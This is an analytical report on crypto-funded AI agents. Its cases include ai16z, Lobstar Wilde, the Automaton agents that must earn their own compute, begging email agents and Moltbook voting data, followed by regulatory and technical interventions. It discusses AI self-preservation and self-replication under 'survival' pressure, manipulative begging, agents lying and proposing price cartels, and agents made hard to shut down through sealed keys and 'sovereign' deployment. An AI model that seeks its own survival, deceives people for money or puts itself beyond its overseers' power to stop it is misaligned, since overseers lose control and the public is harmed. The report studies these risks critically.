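ai16z, later ElizaOS, shows how far the selling of autonomy could go. It started in October 2024 on Daos.fun, a site where people put money into a fund and get tokens in return. The listing described a venture fund "fully managed by Marc AIndreessen", a bot modeled on Andreessen's writings, and his mentions on social media helped push its market cap to almost $100 million. Yet the creator, Shaw Walters, described AI management as a plan at the time, as The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* reports. The AI would run the fund on advice from token holders, and would give more weight to those who held more tokens or had advised well before. Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated*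 stated flatly that month that no AI operated any fund on the site. It also reported that most of ai16z's assets consisted of another token of Walters's own.

The dispute reached court on April 20, 2026. According to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, Gorka Pikabea, a resident of Spain, sued Walters, Eliza Labs and others in federal court in New York on behalf of everyone who had bought the token since October 24, 2024. He mainly accused the defendants of advertising an autonomous fund while Walters and other insiders controlled it. He also accused them of diluting holders when they replaced the original token with a new one after the rebranding, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026).

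Walters called the claim "ridiculous". He said the project couldn't afford to fight it and had settled by handing over its remaining treasury. No court ruled on who had made the fund's decisions, so the allegation is unproven, though the October 2024 reports make it hard to believe the AI was in charge at the start. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* puts the token's market cap after the announcement at about $305,000, down from $2.5 billion, and adds that Walters says he owns none of it.

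Neither side describes an agent that sought money or protection for itself. The documented promotion came from people, who advertised an agent's independence. All four routes describe how money could change an agent's behavior, but here it seems to have mainly changed what people said about the agent. Walters has kept the Eliza software, which the token made famous and many other agents use, and says he will never tie it to a token again.

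Investors in Zerebro go further in *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026), a complaint filed in February in the same court. They accuse Jeffy Yu and Agustín Cortes of selling a token as the backbone of an AI platform that didn't exist, while secretly controlling the token's market. If the allegations are true, Zerebro provides no evidence about how AI agents behave.

### An agent that gave everything away

The AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent its entire treasury to a user on X after misinterpreting data. The Block dates this to February 2025, but the year was probably 2026.

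A competent agent that wanted to keep its money would check the amount before paying a stranger. Lobstar Wilde either didn't have that aim or wasn't competent enough to act on it, and we can't tell which from the transfer alone. The second possibility is only mildly comforting, because a better model in the same role would make fewer such mistakes, whatever its aim.

A person had also either allowed the software to pay out the whole treasury at once or neglected to prevent it. None of the four routes explains the transfer, since The Block reports no promotion or reward that would have encouraged it. The loss did make the agent famous, so people with a stake in its popularity may have been happier that day than people with a stake in its treasury.

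### Agents that stop when the money runs out

Truth Terminal would have stayed online even if GOAT had become worthless, as long as Ayrey paid the bills. In February 2026, a developer who goes by Sigil released software for agents without that support. Conway Research's *Automaton* describes an agent that must pay for its own computing and stops when its balance reaches zero.

On the first run, the software creates an Ethereum wallet, and a person enters a name, a starting prompt and the address of the agent's creator. The model then runs in a loop. On each turn it reads its credit balance, "survival tier" and earlier conversation, decides what to do, uses a tool and looks at the result. It runs on a leading model when it has plenty of money. When money is low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks. In the critical tier it does as little thinking as possible while "seeking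 any path to revenue", and the loop ends if the balance reaches zero.

A successful Automaton can create a child by renting another server, funding a new wallet, writing a starting prompt and letting the child run. It can also edit its own code, but it can't edit the three laws that every child inherits. These forbid it to harm or deceive anyone, and the second requires it to accept death rather than break the first. "Any path to revenue" and "never deceive" will sometimes conflict. The documentation gives the law priority, but that doesn't guarantee that a language model will obey it.

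Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, points out that the goal of the design is survival, not completing a task. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that such agents "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI". The software executive Nader Dabit defended the experiment, arguing that crypto has usually advanced when somebody built something odd. Christopher wanted more such experiments, but in controlled settings.

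The project advertises an AI that needs no human, but according to its documentation, the creator writes the first prompt, can top up the balance with a typed command, and has the right to inspect a log of every change the agent makes to itself. An unpopular Automaton could therefore keep running for as long as its creator funded it.

The design includes two of the four routes, instruction and survival. Instruction could change an Automaton's behavior within a single turn, because its balance is in the text that the model reads. Warnings about running out of energy or money may have had a similar effect in the laboratory. Survival could work across generations, because Automatons that earn more can afford more children, and a parent's prompt can pass on its habits. Neither route necessarily favors self-promotion. An Automaton that cleans up spreadsheets for ten regular customers needs no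 audience. It has a popularity stake only if it earns its money from a token, a following or some other form of attention.

Conway Research's documentation lists the Automatons' rules and commands but doesn't report what they have earned. Christopher, writing three days after the launch, said that nobody had yet verified whether the service that rents servers to the agents worked at any meaningful scale. Some Automatons may have made money since. Two months later, Qu and colleagues found that agents in general had shown little ability to support themselves for long. That is a reason for doubt, but it isn't a measurement of Automatons in particular.

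Power-seeking would be hard to spot here, as at Spore.fun, because an Automaton is supposed to gather money and copy itself. Clearer signs would be changes hidden from its creator's log or tampering with the protected laws. An Automaton with a balance close to zero is under the most pressure, but the tiers also put it on its weakest model, so if agents cheated more when they were poor, either could be the reason. To separate the two, researchers should keep the model the same at every balance. The log of changes and the record of each agent's parents would then be more useful evidence than anything that survives from Spore.fun.

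### Begging by email

*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes more than a dozen emails that journalists at Futurism received over six weeks in the late summer of 2026 from AI agents seeking money. The agents had human names, said in the subject line that they were AI, and said they came from iLands, a company that calls itself a "user-generated agent network". Many offered to write articles for pay, and others offered to check facts or to let the reader name any street on Earth.

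One of them, Yun, wrote that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 from outside the platform. Its listing had attracted no orders in 26 days. "I run on an internal token budget that drains with every action," it wrote, calling the search for work "a survival mechanic". The budget was apparently an allowance for running the agent, not a tradable token. Yun's profile picture appeared to show a preteen child, and Tangermann reports that several agents presented themselves as children.

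This is manipulative self-promotion, but it is much less clearly power-seeking. If iLands makes an agent's operation depend on outside income, then asking for $20 is the assigned task, and a small one. The email also doesn't show that Yun would have stopped. The agent may have been reporting a platform rule, repeating a line from its prompt, or using a sad story because they work on people, and the email could read the same in all three cases.

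It seems most likely that the agents were instructed to beg, because agents with different names made such similar appeals from the same platform. Survival is a weaker explanation, at least for Yun, since begging had earned it nothing. Somebody, perhaps a user or the company, had also set up the network in which agents need money. Tangermann's article doesn't make clear who or what picked the child's face, though it would be more disturbing if an agent chose it than if a user did.

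Yun did show some restraint. It said it had not pitched to another outlet because that outlet refused AI-written work. An agent willing to do anything to stay online would have had little reason not to pitch there anyway.

Even a very poor appeal can make money when sending it costs almost nothing. If an email costs one cent in computing and one reader in 1,000 pays $20, then 1,000 emails cost $10 and bring in $20. The other 999 readers bear most of the burden, in lost time.

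### The agents nobody wrote about

We have records of these agents because somebody found them funny, alarming or worth suing over. Truth Terminal might have stayed an obscure art project if Andreessen hadn't come across it when it had a few dozen followers. Its fans and imitators made thousands of memecoins in its honor, according to Pirate Wires, and hardly anyone remembers more than two. Webull says that practically all of the first wave of agent tokens is now nearly worthless.

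Famous cases make self-promotion look more common among agents than it is. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 agents promote themselves heavily, and 2% of them become famous, compared with 0.1% of the rest. That gives 20 famous promoters and 9 other famous agents. Someone who knew about agents only from the news would conclude that about 69% of them promote themselves heavily, when the true figure is 10%.

A larger sample of tokenized agents wouldn't be enough to fix this, because popularity can also create the stake. Truth Terminal was already loud when it got its token from a stranger who liked it. Suppose, in the same population, that strangers launch tokens for 30% of the loud agents and 3% of the quiet ones, and that the tokens don't change any agent's behavior. With 300 loud agents and 270 quiet ones holding tokens, about 53% of tokenized agents would promote themselves heavily, compared with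 7% of agents without a token. To find a real effect, researchers would have to follow the same agents from before their tokens existed, or assign the tokens at random.

A reader who relied only on lawsuits would also badly overestimate how much humans contribute to what these agents do, and one who relied only on news stories would badly underestimate it. People sue when they have lost money and think that someone deceived them, so court records are full of agents that humans allegedly ran. Journalists prefer stories about an AI that begs, gets rich or gives away its savings, and these stories are usually better if no human helped.

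If an agent had successfully hidden money, the press would have had nothing to report. The press would have eagerly covered an agent caught copying itself to escape its deployer, but these cases contain nothing like that.

To build a fairer record, researchers could draw 200 new agents at random from a launch site's full list on the day they launch, and save everything each one writes and spends, including the many that nobody reads. If none of the 200 had sought power after a year, the true rate among such agents would probably be below 1.5%, because at that rate a sample of 200 would contain no cases only about 5% of the time. This assumes that the records would show any power-seeking, so the researchers would need access to the agents' servers as well as their posts.

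## Platform data: how agents and people respond to votes and token rewards

Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its public records cover obscure agents as well as famous ones, and show what an agent posted before and after it became popular. Agents post in communities called submolts, and comment and vote on each other's posts. An agent's karma is the total approval it has received. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, software that prompts an agent every four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to post.

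Most agents post too rarely to provide much data. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) collected 2.19 million posts from the site's first 61 days and found that the median agent had posted three times.

### Posting more after a hit

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, combined ten public datasets covering January 27 to February 28, with 148,335 agents, 1.04 million posts and 3.16 million comments. To see whether approval makes agents post more, they calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. They took a share above 50% as a sign that the reward had increased posting.

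About 45,000 agents qualified. The share averaged roughly 60% for agents with the most karma and fell steadily to about 35% for agents with a karma of 5. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents, especially popular ones, respond strongly to social rewards.

But 50% is the wrong benchmark. Suppose votes have no effect, and an agent's top post is equally likely to be any of its n posts. On average, half of the other n − 1 posts come after it, so the expected share is

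(n − 1) / 2n

That is 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten and almost 50% for one with a hundred. The 35% at the lower end is about what we'd expect from agents that posted three or four times and ignored their votes. Karma adds up over posts, so agents with more of it have probably posted more, and the share would rise with karma even if agents ignored their votes.

Timing could explain what remains, the rise from 50% to 60%. In Ayan's data, half of all comments appeared within nine days of the launch, while half of all posts took sixteen days to appear. Early posts therefore had a more active audience, and they also had more time to collect votes. An agent that posted at a constant rate all month would tend to have its hit early and write most of its posts afterward.

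### Drifting out of character

Feng and colleagues also compared agents' posts with their personas, the descriptions on their profiles, using software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. Among 9,214 agents with a usable persona and at least three posts, the average similarity fell from 0.345 before the hit to 0.256 after it. Similarity fell for 71% of these agents.

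This comparison is vulnerable to regression to the mean, in which an unusual stretch tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. If readers upvote agents that are writing especially in character, the posts around a hit will be unusually close to the persona, and later posts will fall back whether or not the agent notices its votes. New agents also tend to introduce themselves in posts that resemble a profile. Measured without regard to votes, similarity fell from 0.509 to 0.476 over agents' first week. That decline is smaller than the drop around a hit, but the two aren't directly comparable because the first-week figures are running averages that include comments.

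When Feng and colleagues randomly paired agents' writing with other agents' personas, the median similarity was 0.49. Either the two analyses used scores that can't be compared, or posts before a hit resembled the agent's own persona less than random pairings did. Either way, it's hard to treat a fall to 0.256 as a loss of character.

Feng and colleagues report no controls for these two results. They didn't compare agents that had a hit with similar agents that didn't, or adjust for the site's growth. An easy check would be to pick one of each agent's posts at random, treat it as the hit and repeat the calculation. If similarity fell just as much, the votes would not explain the drop.

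### Shuffling the votes

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, ran a better test. They divided each agent's history into blocks of, for example, ten posts and identified the top and bottom 30% of each block by score. They then measured whether the agent's next block moved toward the top posts and away from the bottom ones. For comparison, they repeated the measurement with the scores shuffled within each block, which preserves any drift over time but removes the link between that drift and the votes.

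The real and shuffled results were almost identical, and both centered on zero, for the wording of posts as well as their meaning. Commenting on a post didn't make an agent's later posts more like it, either.

This result doesn't contradict everything in *MoltNet*, since agents could still post more after a popular post without changing their subject. But if votes had pulled agents away from their personas, the agents should have moved toward whatever got votes. *The Moltbook Files* lists a shift "toward upvoted patterns" among the known risks of agent communities, and this test found no sign of one. The test covers only agents with enough posts to fill two blocks, and averaging could hide a few agents that did respond to votes. It might also miss an agent that began adding a token's name to otherwise unchanged posts.

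A lack of response to votes wouldn't be surprising. El and Zou used an audience's choices to train their models' weights, but votes can change a deployed agent only if the agent or its deployer reads them.

Votes on Moltbook are also a poor measure of what readers liked. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) counted 27,269 agents in the first nine days, yet the top four posts had between 586,000 and 731,000 points each. One agent had published working code for sending 50 votes at once. Three of the four posts came from accounts that Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, identifies as part of a bot farm because they produced nearly a third of all comments and often commented on the same post seconds apart.

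### Talk about money

In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used topic-modeling software to sort the titles of 106,136 English posts, all published by February 4, into 150 clusters, which they then grouped by hand into six themes. Tokens and trading accounted for 18.02% of the posts (19,121), behind consciousness and identity (30.87%) and code and infrastructure (21.99%). The token theme includes market analysis and trading tools, so its share doesn't measure how much agents advertised their own tokens.

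The study quotes an agent as saying, "I want to be the first agent to pay my own server bills." Li, Ma and their co-authors interpret this as an agent that needs revenue for self-preservation. The quotation doesn't establish that motive, since an agent might say the same thing to save its deployer money or because the line suits a site full of agents. The full quotation also joins three fragments with ellipses, and they read like separate post titles, possibly by different agents.

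The researchers openly adopt what philosophers call the intentional stance, which means describing a system as if it had beliefs and desires because this helps predict what it will do. That is a reasonable way to read posts, but the predictions have to be checked against behavior. Their data include no payment or server records, so nobody can tell from them whether any agent paid a bill.

Another agent begged for upvotes and planned to use the fees from a token called CUPIDO to "buy my human a girlfriend". This is self-promotion, though the purpose sounds more like its owner's joke than the agent's own ambition.

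### Tokens for posting

Five days after that dataset ends, token claims flooded the site. Outside developers had introduced MBC-20, which lets an agent claim new tokens by posting a short line of code. A separate website reads these posts and credits the tokens, which the agent can move to a blockchain if it links a wallet. On February 9, 356,484 of the day's 371,221 posts were token operations, according to Ayan. Over the full 61 days, token operations made up 62.8% of all posts.

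Ayan attributes the flood to operators who configured their agents to take part, rather than to agents responding to the reward. A claim also earns the same tokens whether or not anyone reads it, so the reward doesn't depend on popularity. Only 8.2% of token operations received a comment. Zhang and colleagues found one identical claim posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names, which suggests that a few people were running many accounts.

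These posts create another problem for the *MoltNet* results, since they make up 57.2% of that dataset and Feng and colleagues don't mention removing them from the analysis of votes. An agent that chatted for a week and then started claiming tokens would seem to post more and to abandon its persona. But this can't explain all of the drift. Ayan counted 2,580 agents that wrote ordinary posts first and token posts later. Even if all of them were in the sample of 9,214 and drifted, along with half of the remaining agents, the total would be only 64%, not 71%.

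Zhang and colleagues report that posts about crypto had an average score of 34.3, against 96.3 for other posts, although the crypto posts drew 35% more comments. Much of the gap in scores comes from the four giant posts. If none of the four mentioned crypto, removing them lowers the non-crypto average to about 51. The crypto category is also too broad, because the keyword "MOLT" matches the name of the site. Still, there is no evidence here that other agents rewarded token promotion with votes.

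### How many agents people were steering

A security breach revealed that about 17,000 human accounts had registered the site's 1.5 million agents, roughly 88 each on average. People could also post directly as an agent if they had its key. Li tried to estimate how often people intervened by measuring how regularly each agent posted. An agent that OpenClaw activates on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person should post less regularly.

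Li measures how irregularly an agent posts by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Li classes agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between.

The autonomous share is probably too low. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, with no human involved, its score is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time therefore scores 0.71 and is classed as unclear. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three quarters of its wake-ups.

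The human-influenced share may also be too high, because Moltbook shut down for 44 hours in early February. If the calculation treats the shutdown as an ordinary gap, an agent with 20 posts that otherwise posted exactly every four hours scores about 1.5. In short windows after the restart, Li classes 47.9% and then 39.3% of agents as autonomous, though irregular posting is also harder to detect in a short window.

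To validate the method, Li uses the restart, when all agents needed new login credentials. He reports that 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours had irregular timing. But he also writes that agents on timers resumed before people got involved, which conflicts with this result. Other evidence clearly shows some human involvement. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, and that 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate posts.

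Li's most useful result on self-promotion was an incidental finding that promotional and similar content had no significant association with how regularly an agent posted. A deployer can write "advertise the token" into a prompt once and let a timer trigger the posts, so we can't tell from posting rhythm who chose a post's subject, though we may be able to tell who triggered it.

### What token rewards did to people

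Farcaster, a social network similar to X, lets users link crypto wallets to their accounts. In *Beyond Single-Tokenomics*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied 574,829 users with linked wallets, about 64% of the user base, from November 2023 to April 2025. The users are mostly people, but two bots sent 92.4% of the tips in one of the five tokens studied.

Some rewards were tips from other users. Others were calculated from people's activity using formulas, including a weekly payment of $1 to $300 that Farcaster itself made in USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. There were eight combinations of token and payment method in all.

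Yang and colleagues matched each person who received a reward with someone who had behaved similarly but received none. They compared how the two changed between the four weeks before the reward and the four weeks after it. If the rewarded user went from 10 posts a week to 14 and the match went from 10 to 12, the estimated effect would be two extra posts a week. They also checked whether the two groups had followed similar trends before the reward, which *MoltNet* cannot do.

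Posting rose after four of the eight kinds of reward, not counting a fifth that failed this check. The number of likes users received rose after only two. No kind of reward led to more reposts of the user's content, and the formula-based rewards reduced them. Yang and colleagues treat likes and reposts as signs of quality, and conclude that rewards raised quantity more than quality. This is roughly what the multitask model predicts when the number of posts is easier to measure than their quality.

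The fall in reposts needs careful reading because the estimates compare rewarded users with others who posted and were liked about as much, including after the reward. If a reward leads someone to post more and the extra posts bring extra reposts, the estimates leave out that gain. Reposts are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a joke can earn more of them than a careful explanation.

Rewards brought users more followers in four of the eight cases, but Yang and colleagues report neutral or negative effects on how many accounts users followed. They suggest that people who earn tokens focus on promoting themselves. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because seven of the nine tests on following others, including one for linking a wallet, failed the check on earlier trends. Three of those seven had positive estimates. The two that did not fail found no increase.

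People who received rewards more often also had larger increases in posts or followers. Yang and colleagues' regression uses the logarithm of the number of rewards. If it's the natural logarithm, doubling the number of formula-based rewards in DEGEN, a volatile token, goes with about 9 more weekly posts, and doubling the number of USDC rewards goes with about 168 more followers. The paper describes the coefficients, about 13 posts and 243 followers, as increases per reward, which is incorrect for a logarithm. For USDC, follower growth could also be causing the rewards, since Farcaster pays users according to their engagement, and people whose following is growing fast are likely to be paid more often.

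### Self-promotion without a record of power

The Farcaster results make it plausible that a token reward would lead an agent's deployer to produce more posts, but they don't show that the agent would do so by itself. Agents on Moltbook posted plenty of promotion, but votes didn't change what they wrote about in the strongest test, and the largest response to tokens came from instructions people had given. People may also have driven much of the other promotion. Li found that promotional content rose from 21% of posts on January 31 to 28% after the restart, and he thinks operators with something to sell were the quickest to reconnect.

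Moltbook's records are much less informative about power-seeking because they include posts, comments and votes, but not an agent's instructions or what it did on its own server. Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like access keys in posts and comments, and their wider search for sensitive information found 8,118 matches from a single agent. They suspect that some operators were using automated tools to harvest credentials. If so, the agents were probably following instructions.

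Reach is easier to measure. Li, Li and Zhou ranked agents each day by how much attention they received from other well-connected agents. The leaders kept changing, and no agent stayed dominant during the period they studied, though some may have tried to.

The token claims are also ambiguous, because Ayan can't tell who controls the linked wallets or who wanted the tokens. The line about server bills would be evidence of power-seeking only if wallet and hosting records showed an agent paying for its own server when its deployer hadn't asked it to and couldn't easily stop it.

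## Interventions: changing who is paid, when and for what

A deployer could agree to sell an agent's tokens slowly, take a salary instead of tokens, or hand the wallet to trustees. X can cut off apps that pay for posts, regulators can punish hidden promotion, and a hosting company can switch off a server. Hardly anyone has tested these measures on AI agents, so the case for them rests mostly on theory and results from other fields.

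Changing how deployers are paid gives them less reason to prompt an agent to promote a token, or to keep whichever version of the agent gets the most trades. It doesn't stop traders from filling an agent's mentions with talk of a token, which seems to be how Truth Terminal came to promote GOAT so heavily.

### Selling on a schedule

If a lock-up has a single end date, the deployer can time publicity to raise the price on that day. Selling the tokens in small, fixed amounts leaves no single day to target. Suppose a program sells 1/52 of the deployer's tokens every week for a year, and the deployer can't pause it or speed it up. An hour of publicity that earned $6,000 in the earlier example now earns about $115 ($6,000/52) if its effect on the price lasts a week. An hour of improvement at the start of the year earns between $1,000 and $2,000, depending on how quickly buyers notice it.

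Improvement's advantage over publicity shrinks as the tokens run out. With m weekly sales left, improvement earns at least 1,000m/52 dollars and publicity earns 6,000/52 dollars, so improvement is sure to earn more only while m is above six. Adding new tokens to the schedule as old ones sell would postpone the last six sales for as long as the deployer stays.

All this assumes that the price eventually reflects the agent's quality, which it may never do for a memecoin. A lock-up also covers only the tokens that people know the deployer owns. On Pump.fun, a deployer can use a second wallet to buy a quarter of the supply at launch and sell it whenever they like. Token holders who hope to sell to somebody more optimistic next week also have little reason to demand a lock-up.

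### Salaries and payment for finished work

A fixed fee cuts the link between pay and attention. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, a fixed fee is preferable when only part of a job is easy to measure. But someone has to fund the fee, and a shop that uses an agent to answer customers can pay the deployer out of its sales. If the agent's only income is creator fees, a salary of $3,000 a month requires $1 million of monthly trading at Pump.fun's 2025 rate of 0.3%. A deployer who expects to lose the salary when trading falls too low to fund it still has a stake in the agent's popularity.

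A cap on fees might be more practical. If a deployer could keep the first $36,000 and the rest went to an unrelated cause, the deployer would earn nothing from a scandal after that point. But the deployer could launch another token, so the cap would have to cover all of a person's tokens, which is hard to enforce when anyone can open a new wallet.

Paying an agent for each completed service, such as fixing a software bug, rewards usefulness if the customer can check the work before paying. It doesn't guarantee honesty. Some agents in the vending machine experiments lied to competitors and proposed price cartels, even though they earned their money by selling snacks.

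Popularity can also affect an agent's income through ratings. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) mentions ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard that combines agents' identities with reputation and economic incentives. If customers choose agents by reputation, an agent gains from a good rating whether it earned the rating or bought it. If only paying customers could leave ratings, each fake rating would cost the price of a job, but an agent that secretly hired itself would get most of that money back.

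### The trust planned for Truth Terminal

In October 2024, Andy Ayrey announced that a trust or similar entity would take over Truth Terminal's wallet and promised to leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to govern them, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*.

The foundation he set up also took charge of the project's intellectual property. When it sold some of its Fartcoin on January 21, 2025, the buyer had to agree not to sell in a way that affected the market price, ChainCatcher reported. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* says Ayrey's condition was that the tokens be "held responsibly". This condition is the closest thing to a lock-up in the bot's history, but it restricted the buyer and protected the price of a token the foundation still owned.

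The money was no longer under one man's sole control, but some of the proceeds went into GOAT, so the money depended on the bot's popularity at least as much as before. Trustees who wanted to reduce that dependence would instead sell the tokens for dollars.

They would also need to be willing to switch the agent off, which is hard to reconcile with this foundation's aim of making Truth Terminal autonomous. Qu and colleagues cite an October 2025 BBC headline that describes the bot as "fighting to become a person".

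### X and the apps that paid for posts

X's general limit during the Spore.fun experiment was 2,400 posts a day for each account. The original Spore.fun agent averaged about 143 a day, including replies, so the limit didn't restrict it. A much lower cap would reduce the number of promotional posts but not their share, since an agent allowed 20 posts a day could use all 20 to promote its token.

X's automation rules forbid unsolicited automated replies and require X's approval for AI reply bots. Its 2025 authenticity policy bans fake accounts and artificial engagement. These rules could cover a network of bots that like each other's posts, but probably not an openly automated account that praises its own token once a day to people who chose to follow it.

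On January 15, 2026, X changed its developer rules to forbid apps that reward users for posting, and it revoked those apps' access to its API, which outside software uses to read and write posts. The change affected "InfoFi" (short for "information finance") apps, which had been rewarding people for posting about crypto. Kaito, the best known, gave them points called yaps. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, expected the site to improve "once the bots realize they’re not getting paid anymore", as quoted in The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026).

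The ban hurt the apps immediately. OECD's *X Bans AI-Driven InfoFi Apps After Spam Crisis, Causing Crypto Token Crash* (2026) reports that Kaito's Yaps and a similar product, Cookie DAO's Snaps, shut down. ForkLog reported that Kaito's token fell from $0.70 to $0.55, and other outlets gave somewhat smaller drops. COIN360's *API Crackdown on Rewarded Posting Forces InfoFi Projects to Pivot* put the whole category's loss at over 10% of about $367 million, or at least about $37 million.

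These prices show that traders thought the apps needed X, but they don't show that the spam stopped. Spirkovski, in *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform*, reported that bots produced 7.75 million crypto posts on January 9, before the ban. That was a rise of 1,224%, which implies a normal daily level of about 585,000. A one-day spike of that size would probably have come down without any ban, so a fair test would have to compare several ordinary weeks before the ban with several after it.

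Some of the promotion also moved beyond X when Kaito replaced its open leaderboard with a marketing service that works with creators in tiers and extends to YouTube and TikTok. The ban matters less for tokenized agents because apps don't pay most of them for each post. A deployer who holds the agent's token gains from a popular post regardless of X's API policy or Kaito's service.

A label might influence those deployers. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) reports that showing accounts' locations reduced activity by those that had misrepresented them. A similar label could state whether an account's operator owns the token it discusses. The comparison is loose, partly because X can detect locations itself but would have to rely on operators to declare their wallets. Crypto also made up only 1.8% of the original posts in that study.

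### Securities, endorsements and market abuse

On February 27, 2025, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, saying they didn't consider a typical memecoin a security. They reasoned that buyers don't pool their money in a business run by the promoters, and that buyers hope to profit from speculation rather than from anyone's managerial work. Sellers therefore didn't have to register such tokens, and buyers didn't get the protection of securities law. The statement had no legal force, and the staff warned that calling a product a memecoin wouldn't settle whether it was a security.

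A token's price is more likely to follow an agent's usefulness if holders receive a share of the agent's revenue, but such a token also looks more like a security. A deployer who wants to avoid registering it therefore does better with a token that comes with no promises to holders and whose price depends on hype. US law also requires people who are paid to promote a security to disclose what they received, and that duty doesn't apply if the token isn't a security.

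The Federal Trade Commission's *Endorsement Guides* call for clear disclosure of any connection between an endorser and a seller that people wouldn't expect and that would affect how much they trust the endorsement. Since 2023, the guides' definition of an endorser has included anything that appears to be a person, which covers virtual influencers and presumably AI agents. The guides are the commission's interpretation of a general ban on deception, so it still has to prove deception in each case. A separate rule, in effect since October 2024, bans knowingly selling or buying fake followers to misrepresent someone's influence for commercial purposes.

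Disclosure would help most with an agent that poses as a neutral analyst while its deployer owns the tokens it recommends. It would probably help less with an agent that shares its name with a token. After people learned what was in Truth Terminal's wallet, they sent it hundreds of other tokens, so a notice listing an agent's holdings could advertise them.

Under the European Union's *Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation*, people commit market manipulation if they buy a crypto asset, voice an opinion about it in the media and profit from the effect on its price, unless they properly disclose the conflict of interest when they voice the opinion. This rule has applied since December 30, 2024. It closely matches the case of a deployer who holds a token and runs an agent that promotes it.

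The rules cover assets that trade on a crypto trading platform, or whose backers have applied to list them on one, even if the promoter lives outside the EU. They probably don't cover a token that trades only on Pump.fun's bonding curve, and the great majority of new tokens never trade anywhere else. The regulation's transition period for existing crypto firms ended on July 1, 2026, so more of the platforms that list tokens should now be supervised under it.

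### Who is liable when the promoter is software

An AI agent can't itself pay a fine or go to prison, so these rules have to apply to a person or a company. Courts and governments have mostly treated agents as somebody's product or tool. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let a product liability suit against a chatbot's developers go ahead after a teenager's suicide. Under the governance framework for AI agents that Singapore issued in January 2026, organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026).

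That works well if one company writes the prompt, owns the tokens and runs the server. GOAT is a harder case, because different people launched the token, got the bot to endorse it and approved its posts. The EU's ban on spreading misleading information applies to people who knew, or should have known, that the information was misleading. A deployer who lets an agent read thousands of messages from token holders should expect it to repeat them, but a court would still have to decide how closely the deployer should have monitored it.

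Qu and colleagues consider giving self-funded agents a limited legal status, somewhat like a company's, so that a court could sue them, fine them or make them carry insurance. They warn that a deployer could then use the agent to avoid liability. Their preferred version lets courts freeze or seize the agent's funds while keeping people liable if they enabled the deployment or profited from it. Token holders also profit, and it is unclear which of them should be liable. Someone who bought $50 of a token has gained from the agent's promotion in the same way as its deployer, but had no control over the agent.

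### Who can still stop an agent

A judge's order to shut down an agent works only if somebody can carry it out. A trusted execution environment makes the order harder to carry out because it keeps the agent's signing key out of the deployer's reach. The hardware also produces a proof that the running code matches a published version, so outsiders can tell if someone has changed it.

*Sovereign Agents* defines "sovereignty" as "the practical absence of unilateral override power" over whether a system keeps running. By that definition, an agent's sovereignty depends on where it runs, not on how clever it is or whether it wants to survive. Hu and Rong rate Spore.fun as close to the maximum and write that even its developers couldn't terminate the agents, but they had reported in an earlier case study that the developers kept a kill switch. A sealed key also doesn't stop anyone from turning the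 machine off.

In an experiment reported in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (August 2026), the deployer of an agent on a public blockchain permanently gave up the power to change the rules that govern its updates. Calling such an agent "unstoppable" leaves out that someone who holds the key can still act as the agent, and that harmful inputs can still shape what it does later. In the basic version, the program computes the agent's neural network weights from the secret key, so nobody can train the network toward a chosen behavior. That would keep training from turning popularity into self-promotion, but only because the network has never learned anything.

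An agent that runs a capable language model needs much more from other people. Unless it runs an open model on rented hardware, the model's provider can refuse its requests. The host can also stop the server, which Qu and colleagues point out disables an agent that runs in one place, however much money it has. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) notes, in a piece of design fiction about agents whose owners have died, that companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can freeze them. A memecoin usually has no issuer who can freeze it.

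Some of these suppliers are easier to replace than others. If each of ten hosts independently had an 80% chance of turning an agent away, the chance that at least one would accept it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Christopher describes a service, built for the Automaton agents, that rents out servers without requiring an account or an identity check, so an agent might need fewer than ten tries.

An audience is much harder to replace. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong call X a single point of failure for Truth Terminal because the site could have suspended it, but later write that no platform has the power to remove agents on decentralized infrastructure. That may be true of an agent that only trades on a blockchain. An agent that depends on attention needs to be where its readers are, and it could lose most of them overnight if X banned it, even if nobody could shut down its server or take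 its key.

Cutting off an agent's money may not stop it for good. Hu and Fangting observe that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but not die, since anyone can revive it by adding money to its wallet. Token holders would have a reason to do so, though it would only work if someone had kept the agent's files.

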